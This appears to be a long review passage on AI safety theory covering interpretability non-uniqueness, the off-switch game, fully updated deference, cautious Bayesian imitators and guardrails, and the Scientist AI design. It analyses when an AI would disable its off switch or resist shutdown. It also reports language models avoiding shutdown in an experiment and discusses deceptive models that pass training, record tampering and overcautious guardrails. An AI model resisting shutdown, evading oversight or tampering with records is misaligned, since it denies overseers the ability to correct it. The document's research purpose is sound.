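Researchers can also catch a map that merely contains a lookup table by testing it on new material. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, and its accuracy was low. If researchers always required this test, few of the flexible map's successes on random networks would look impressive.

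### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first proposing an algorithm. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Some researchers have hoped this would produce a complete list of the features the model really uses.

A model's activations may not have a unique list of features. Suppose they represent red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. An autoencoder with four features could use red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time. It could also use one feature for each combination, with one active at a time. Both rebuild the activations perfectly. The second is sparser, so the usual training would favour it, but most people would find the first more informative.

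Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the list depends on chance. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. In a model with 160 million parameters, 42 percent of the features had a close match. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, only 30 percent did. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

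Some of the unmatched features were more than noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. A safety team that searched only one autoencoder's features for a worrying one could therefore miss a feature that would have appeared with another seed.

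Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a training objective with many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Some of these solutions may fit better than others, so this isn't quite observational equivalence. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement probably comes from stopping early. An older type of autoencoder also gave more consistent features. But larger autoencoders agreed less, so scale may not lead to a single list of features.

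### Results from language models

Larger models cannot be searched exhaustively, but by late 2026 researchers had found ways to test narrower claims about them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim. They calculate D, the average evidence (log-likelihood ratio) per experiment for the true mechanism over the nearest alternative that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, a method that is certain to establish it needs at least ln(1/α)/D experiments on average, where α is the acceptable risk of a false claim. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300.

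One example is a pair of small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have identical outputs at a chosen delay. Those outputs provide no evidence about which network is which, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They then looked for the attention heads that carry the answer in six language models with GPT-2 small's architecture. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. A set of heads counted as sufficient if transplanting its activations from another prompt produced that prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time. All six models were at least 98.9 percent accurate on the task. In the original GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. In the other five models, which differed from one another only in their random seed, it had two, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible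 pairs was sufficient in each.

A precise enough question can therefore have a unique answer, even in a language model. But this question concerns only where the model's answer passes through, not the algorithm that produces it. The result also depends on the threshold, since at 95 percent some of the five models needed three heads.

He and colleagues then tested seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They established 220 of 223 claims that some set of heads of at most a given size was sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim. One sufficient set is enough to prove such a claim, so the proof does not rule out other sets. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient is harder, because every smaller set has to fail. Testing every single head in a model took about a thousand interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. They could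 determine the exact minimum size in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the minimum was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

Individual neurons seem to be more interchangeable than heads. Yavuz asked three models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Changing 12 selected neurons could make a model rank "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The sample is small, and the search would have missed any alternatives outside the 12 neurons.

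It is less clear whether rival circuits in language models compute different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that structurally different circuits implemented the same function. If that is typical, researchers who disagree about where a computation happens may still be right about the algorithm. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different defensible choices of analysis produced different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor therefore can't assume that two circuits for the same behaviour amount to the same explanation.

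### Do explanations need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics without worrying about which is true. This reply is good when the competing explanations agree about everything the user cares about, which is the standard Skalse and colleagues apply to reward data.

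It fails when the rival explanations disagree about an intervention that someone plans to make. In the tiny network, "A alone" predicts every output correctly. But if the output were a dangerous behaviour and a developer deleted A to remove it, B would still produce it. Language models have similar backups. When somebody disables one layer, later layers compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect.

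A preference for simpler explanations would not have helped this developer. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can favor one over the other. The correct explanation, that both neurons contribute, is the most complex of the three.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the more ambitious view that every network contains one true explanation of its behaviour. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is much stricter than matching outputs, and it would exclude many circuits that reach the right answer through different steps. But *The Dead Salmons* points out that even if there is one true explanation, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Comparing an algorithm's steps with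 activations also requires a map between them, so researchers again have to decide which maps to allow.

Another proposal, which Méloux and colleagues favour, is to demand several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. If at least one candidate explanation fits perfectly, adding a new kind of test can shrink the set of candidates that do, but cannot enlarge it. The set shrinks only if the new test provides a separating observation, so a second test that resembles the first adds little.

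*The Dead Salmons* argues for treating interpretation as statistical inference. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends a similar check for AI, in which researchers apply the method they used on a trained network to networks with random weights and see whether it finds an explanation there too.

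The check can take little compute. If a result is better on the trained network than on all of 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper tried the check with 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model. Linear probes on any layer of the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and random layers preserved it. For parts of speech, probes did better on the trained model than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

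Comparisons like this guard against finding an algorithm where there is none, as happened with the flexible maps in untrained models. They don't help researchers choose between two explanations of a network that has learned something, since both may easily beat the random baseline. The paper therefore also recommends reporting every explanation that passes the tests. If researchers have tested the tiny network only for circuit error, they should report that either neuron is sufficient, not that the mechanism is A.

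## The off-switch argument

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to remove this reason. The robot should aim at whatever the human wants, be unsure what that is, and treat the human's use of the switch as evidence about it. Russell, a co-author, returned to the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

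The off-switch game is an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share the same payoff but the machine doesn't know what determines it. The machine therefore has to infer the human's goals while acting on their behalf.

### Why an uncertain machine defers

The machine is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, shut itself down (worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and waiting. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

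Suppose the human stops the action exactly when U is negative. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so the machine's options are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- shutting down: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the machine assigns nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

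For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human prevents every loss.

A confident machine gains less from deferring but still gains something. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which a digital assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

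The argument only requires Rob to learn from Alice's answer whether the booking is better than no booking, not to work out her whole reward function. Some of the ambiguity in rewards inferred from behaviour is therefore harmless here. For example, reward shaping doesn't change the difference in value between two courses of action in the same environment.

### What the human's response has to reveal

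The argument assumes that the machine's goal is already to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving a machine this goal as a difficult open problem. The argument also requires realizability, meaning that the machine's prior includes the human's true preferences, and identifiability, meaning that the human's response carries information about them.

Lasting uncertainty about U is not enough to make the machine defer. Suppose the machine still assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10, but the human now presses the switch with probability 0.4 whatever U is. The machine is as uncertain as before and expects the human to press the switch just as often. But deferring is now worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while acting is worth 2, so the machine acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the human's choice is independent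 of U, deferring is never better than the better of the other two options.

Uncertainty therefore makes the machine defer only where the human's response would help resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed, for example, that no behaviour can distinguish a person who would like the action and chooses well from one who would hate it but always chooses what is worst for them. Both would let the action go ahead, so if their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and U is +10 or −10 as before, deferring and acting are both worth 2. If asking lowered the value of deferring even slightly, the machine would act without permission, even if its prior included the truth.

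Real people are neither perfect nor random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that it will defer if and only if

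|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β = 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time. If σ is 10, the machine defers whenever μ is between −10 and 10. If it then learns enough to halve σ, it defers only when μ is between −2.5 and 2.5. Learning about people can therefore greatly narrow the range of μ in which the machine defers to them.

This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a small error rate can end deference even when the human is a competent adult. If Alice's answers are wrong with probability e, asking her is worth 40.5 − 41e. Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if e exceeds about 1.2 percent.

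Rob might still want to hear her answer, but with an error rate of 2 percent, he would book the hotel even if she said no. Neth concludes that valuing information is not the same as deferring, because a machine that defers must give up the option of ignoring what it hears.

One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch argument was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying a good prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

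More answers would help if Alice's errors were independent. With an error rate of 2 percent, the majority of three answers would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, and deferring to it would again be best. But if Alice is deceiving herself about what she wants, she may give the same wrong answer three times.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the assumption of realizability. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the kind of assistance game that the off-switch game is based on. In his example, the human's preferences depend on a number θ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ (either 2 or −50). With probability 0.1, a sign error in the program makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead (either 2 or 54).

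A machine with this error prefers the risky action under every hypothesis it considers. It can learn about θ from the human's instructions, but nothing it could learn would make it choose the safe action. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the human loses 50 in each. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.9. A shutdown button doesn't help, because none of the machine's hypotheses gives it a reason to obey.

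Carey then considers a machine whose program forces it to obey shutdown commands. The human can now tell it to take the safe action, and can shut it down if it starts on the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the machine can find a way to avoid the button, the problem returns. Designers could compensate the machine for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down, but this works only if the machine would lose something by avoiding the button. It will avoid the button for even a slight gain.

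A defender could reply that such errors fall outside the theorem's scope, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do leave misspecification to future work. Designers could also give the machine a broader prior. Carey objects that reasoning about every possible world and goal is intractable, so designers would need approximations, which could contain errors of their own. A broader prior may also worsen identifiability, as can happen with richer models of raters' beliefs.

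Another possible safeguard is to check the machine's model against human behaviour. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a machine should obey every instruction for a trial period, and keep obeying permanently if its model predicts those instructions badly. Carey describes an error that this check would miss. If the machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action, it can predict the human's instructions perfectly, pass the check, and choose the bad action every time. Its hypothesis gives the right distribution over the data it records but is wrong about what the human wants.

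### Once the machine has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection they call the problem of fully updated deference.

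In the earlier example, if the machine can find out without the human whether U is positive, disabling the switch and then deciding is worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If the human makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, deferring is worth only 5, so the machine would rather disable the switch.

If the machine learns people's true preferences, it will act on them, but it may not let anybody turn it off. A commenter on the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means willing to accept correction. If the machine's final beliefs are wrong, it will resist shutdown much as a machine with a fixed goal would.

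*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. Once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it has no further reason to listen to them. The essay also includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder.

Russell replied that the machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal probability zero. He added that if the learned goal were only slightly wrong, so that people got at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. It can also foresee this and protect itself from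 shutdown in advance.

Russell is right that the paperclip example depends on a failure of realizability, but Yudkowsky's reply also applies when the prior contains the truth and human behaviour can't identify it. Suppose the machine gives the truth probability 0.1 and an observationally equivalent rival probability 0.9. If an action is worth −10 under the true hypothesis and +10 under the rival, its expected value is 8. No human behaviour can change those odds, so the machine will take the action. As *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* explains, an agent that expects no more evidence behaves as if its goal were a weighted average of the goals it still considers possible.

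Russell also argued that continuing to observe people is an action, so the machine should ask permission for it unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This reply works only as long as the machine expects to learn something from the answer.

Fully updated deference can therefore be an objection about realizability or identifiability, depending on why the machine's final beliefs are wrong. If both conditions hold and the machine has enough evidence, it may still stop deferring, but by then it will know what people want.

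### When the human and the machine know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

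| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75.

The assistant's model is correct and the human's response is informative, so neither realizability nor identifiability is at issue. Together they have enough information to make the right choice, but each has only part of it. If the assistant could tell the human everything it had observed, always deferring would again be optimal. In practice, that would require solving the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

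Giving the human a little more information can make the assistant defer less, even when it raises the average payoff. In a second example, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant always asks. If the human sees the full version number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

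Garber and colleagues consider this a problem even though the human benefits in both examples, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything a person cares about. If it doesn't, a policy that bypasses the human to increase that payoff could do harm, and the objection then also concerns realizability.

Having several machines can also undermine deference even when both conditions hold. Agrawal and colleagues study pairs of machines that would each defer if the other were off. If the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, the machines also defer as a pair. If their effects combine in some other ways, at least one machine may prefer to act without permission.

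### Shutdown that doesn't depend on learning preferences

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine contains serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. Several proposals from 2025 are similarly meant to make shutdown depend less on what the machine has learned about human preferences.

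*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept shutdown, even if the agent doesn't want what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's separate rewards so that those for safety always take priority over those for its task. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but requires preferences about outcomes to be independent of preferences about shutdown.

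Designers who use separate safety rewards still have to specify what counts as a shutdown request or as interference with the switch. This is probably easier than specifying a prior that includes all human preferences and can be narrowed down from behaviour. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that designers need better evidence of the danger before accepting this loss.

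Thorstad's main empirical example is an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models that continuing a task would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. But when researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, including how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad also points out that Schlatter and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm.

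Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when a machine is more uncertain about preferences than the evidence justifies, it is more willing to defer but less useful, because it is worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss in usefulness is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

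## Safety guarantees for Bayesian imitators and guardrails

In the off-switch game, a machine stops deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from people. Designers could instead make a machine ask for help or refuse to act whenever its credible hypotheses disagree about something important. Several papers since 2021 prove safety guarantees for machines like this. The papers explicitly assume that the truth has positive prior probability, but their guarantees differ in how far they also require the data to single it out.

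### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a machine that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory covered only situations that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, so one bad action can have permanent effects.

The imitator starts with a prior over models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action in every situation. It updates this prior only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

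1. It ranks the models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

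Suppose three models of a loan officer have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator drops the third model. If the first model gives a 0.9 probability that the officer approves an application and the second gives 0.7, the imitator approves with probability 0.7, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks the officer with probability 0.2. If the second model gave approval a probability of zero, the imitator would never approve without asking.

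While the true model stays in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. This guarantee doesn't require identifiability. If two models never differ in the probability they give to any action, the imitator can keep both without asking the demonstrator anything.

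The method also helps when a hypothesis matches the truth until a critical step. In the earlier example, such a hypothesis had 99 times the weight of the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian predictor made the same mistake. With α below 0.01, this imitator would keep both hypotheses and ask for help at the critical step, because they disagree there.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The probability of each "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature, which gives 531,441 possible models of her. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of about 12,300 requests each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

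The imitator was very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. The imitator used 0.11 instead, which came from a rival model about four million times less probable than the best-supported one.

The theorems guarantee much less than this. They bound the expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, so the imitator must eventually ask less often, but in the restaurant example the bound is about 2 × 10^50. By another theorem, events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0005, its bound for a single decision is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^-14,700. The guarantee is more useful for actions the demonstrator would never take, since the imitator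 never takes these on its own while the true model is in the set.

### How many questions the imitator needs

Cohen also described the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), as a way to limit the damage from mesa-optimizers, learned programs that pursue their own goals. In the comments, Paul Christiano gave an example in which the imitator would have to ask very many questions.

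Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about the demonstrator and 1,000 decisions. On each decision, a different hypothesis predicts an action that none of the others predict. That hypothesis is wrong on 999 of the decisions. On the remaining one it is true, and the action predicted by the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask the demonstrator every time. If w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the total error of a Bayesian predictor is at most ln(1/w), which is about 7 here.

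Cohen accepted this and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he found the example unrealistic, because most false models of a person would make mistakes early. Ruling them out would quickly raise the weight of the truth. After that, the number of questions would depend on the odds between the truth and the false hypotheses that stay accurate until an opportune moment.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for this later stage. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and the truth has a weight of at least δ. The predictor answers by itself only when the hypotheses supporting one answer outweigh those supporting the other by more than ε, or when no remaining hypothesis supports the other. Under this rule, it needs to ask roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for people who behave deterministically, but he thought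 ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. The argument about malign hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior is largely about the size of this ratio.

### Whether training resembles deployment

Kosoy also disagreed with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about what realizability achieves. She had suggested training a model on environments drawn at random from a prior. Hubinger worried that the model might behave well in training and badly afterwards. Kosoy answered that the model couldn't distinguish the real environment from the training ones, because realizability lets us treat the real environment as another draw from the same prior.

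Hubinger had taken realizability to mean only that the truth has some prior weight. He thought training a neural network resembles finding the single most probable model, so a deceptive model that does equally well in training would win if it had more prior weight than the honest one. Kosoy explained that she meant something more quantitative, in that the guarantees weaken as the prior weight of the real environment shrinks. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty then lies in this assumption, but he doubted that it applied in practice.

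His doubt is reasonable if the real environment has a very small weight. Suppose the weight is one in a billion and training samples a million environments from the prior. The chance that the real one is among them is about 0.1 percent, so a model that misbehaves only there would almost certainly pass. More generally, a model that fails with probability ε in environments drawn from the prior can fail with probability up to ε/w in an environment of weight w. Kosoy's argument therefore requires the real environment to be fairly typical of the prior, which is a much stronger condition than being in the prior.

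### A guardrail that uses the worst credible estimate

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the imitator's kind of caution to a guardrail, which checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm is too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true, and averaging over the theories could underestimate it if most of them are wrongly optimistic.

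They begin with observations drawn independently from one distribution. If the true theory has positive prior weight and no two theories have the same distribution, then by Doob's theorem the true theory's posterior converges to 1. The guardrail can then use the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, this estimate can't be below the true harm probability, because a theory with a lower posterior and a lower harm estimate than the true theory would have a smaller product. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes.

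The method can fail without identifiability, the condition that theories have different distributions. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and gives some action a harm probability of 0.5, while an observationally equivalent theory has a posterior of 0.8 and gives the action a harm probability of 0.2. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.1 for the true theory and 0.16 for the other, so the guardrail uses the other theory's harm probability of 0.2 instead of the true 0.5, and no amount of data will correct the error.

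An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result that requires neither independence nor identifiability. For any d between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − d that the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below d times its prior.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability. Given the data so far, the expected future value of this reciprocal is never higher than its current value, so the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. With a prior of 0.01, for example, the reciprocal starts at 100, and the chance that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 5 percent. The posterior therefore stays above 0.0005 with probability at least 0.95.

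The guardrail can select theories in the same way as the imitator, with α below 0.0005, and take the highest harm estimate among them. With probability at least 0.95, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05. A rival with a prior of 0.99 predicts that observation with certainty, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory falls to about 0.0005 and stays there. An average over theories would then give the true theory almost no weight, but the guardrail would still take its harm estimate into account.

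Unfortunately, the guardrail also takes false theories into account. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.01 and α is 0.0005, the set could contain up to 1,981 theories, and any one of them could block an action.

More data can remove some of these theories, but not those that are observationally equivalent to the truth. Suppose a theory predicts the same data as the truth, except that it gives a harmless action a 50 percent chance of causing harm. If the posterior of this theory is 0.01, a guardrail that allows at most a 1 percent risk will reject the action forever. Averaging over the theories would put the risk at 0.5 percent, and the guardrail would allow the action. Trying the action would distinguish the theories, but the guardrail prevents that. So non-identification no longer makes the guardrail unsafe, but can make it permanently overcautious. Bengio and colleagues list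 overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### Harm and records of harm

The guarantee is about the theory that generates the data, which may not be the theory the designers care about. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in what they mean by harm: the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred in one theory, and when harm has been recorded in the other. While the recording process works, both theories predict the same data, so the data never change their relative odds. Even perfect records therefore provide no evidence that would lead the guardrail to favour the intended meaning.

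If recording fails, the posterior shifts toward the wrong theory. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely, and a harmful event goes unrecorded. If the first theory gave "no harm" a probability of 0.01 and the second gave it 0.99, the posterior of the first falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A second failure reduces it to about 0.0001. With α = 0.0005, the guardrail then drops the first theory, which has the meaning the designers intended. Mislabelled videos favour the human simulator over the direct translator in the same way.

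Bengio and colleagues point out that, if α is small enough, both theories will probably be in the set until the first failure. If the intended theory classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can try to reject the first action that would tamper with them. This is a good safeguard against tampering that the theory predicts, but it is less useful if the records were unreliable from the start, because the intended theory then starts losing weight with the first wrong record.

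### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list specifies which features count toward the reward. Each reward is the number of the arm's features that are on the list, plus random noise that averages zero. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 rounds. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first.

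A guardrail with access to the true list almost eliminated explosions when it allowed only small risks. Explosions were common when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action, because the risk accumulates over many actions. Twenty-five actions with a 10 percent risk each will cause at least one explosion about 93 percent of the time.

The worst-case guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

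The theorem guarantees 95 percent reliability here only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The test conditions are also favourable, because the true list is always among the candidates and the agent always sees whether the machine has exploded. A guardrail for a real AI system would have to consider far more theories and might receive faulty records.

### Scientist AI

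*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more ambitious design called Scientist AI. Its main component, the predictor, is a network that approximates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, given a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to stop it from developing goals. A guardrail releases or withholds answers based on the predictor's estimates of harm.

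Most written text consists of claims that may be false. A step called contextualization therefore turns each claim into a record of who made it, where and when. For example, one record is that the Flat Earth Society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

Users will want to know whether a claim is true, not just whether somebody made it. Whenever the data include "A wrote X", training must therefore treat "X is true" as a latent (unobserved) statement that might help explain why A wrote X. A second network, the Explainer, proposes these and other latent statements, and the predictor estimates their probabilities. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what people would say about it. This is the paper's main defence against producing a human simulator.

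The paper explicitly requires realizability, meaning that the class contains at least one correct causal model and every model has positive prior weight. It doesn't require identifiability. It notes that the data can't distinguish some models, such as one in which a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true, but this ambiguity is harmless.

The data must also be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it must come to provide as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together would. This excludes datasets that permanently omit something important and observable, but it doesn't help distinguish models that differ only in what nobody can observe. Suppose there are two candidate models, equally likely and observationally equivalent. Finding out which is true would take one bit of information, and the observable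 variables provide none, so even an empty dataset would meet the requirement.

Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best we can generally do is infer their probabilities. Their convergence result for true-or-false answers covers only observable statements deducible from the data, which they point out excludes most statements. For the rest, the predictor should approach the correct posterior probability. But no amount of data would change even a perfect predictor's prior odds between equivalent models. Bengio and colleagues would still call this predictor honest, because they define honesty as reporting the posterior without any ulterior aim.

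### What latent statements mean

The predictor may also learn a meaning of "X is true" that differs from the one people intend. Suppose X is "this compound is safe". The predictor could instead learn the meaning "a competent expert who ran the usual tests would conclude that this compound is safe". Both meanings can explain what experts write, and they give different answers only for compounds whose dangers the usual tests miss.

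The paper relies on two assumptions here, and it describes them as "empirical adequacy premises" that it has not proved.

Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give a central role to facts about the world as well as to what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that the world causes people's beliefs, that one fact can explain many people's claims, and that facts, unlike people's claims, have to be consistent with one another. These are good reasons to expect the predictor to represent facts. But what an expert would conclude is also a fact. A causal model could represent both the compound's safety and the expert's conclusion, and still attach the words "this compound is safe" to the conclusion.

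Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee this. Their main argument, which they call semantic anchoring, is that a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, and with relevant measurements and claims. They expect a reading whose hidden meaning differs from the intended one to fit this evidence less well or to need a longer description.

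Measurements are the most useful of these anchors. If experts called a compound safe and direct measurements later showed that it was poisonous, the data contain an observation that separates the truth from expert opinion. Paraphrases and logical consequences are less useful because a careful expert's conclusions are consistent too. An expert who concludes that a compound is safe will also say, in any language, that it isn't dangerous.

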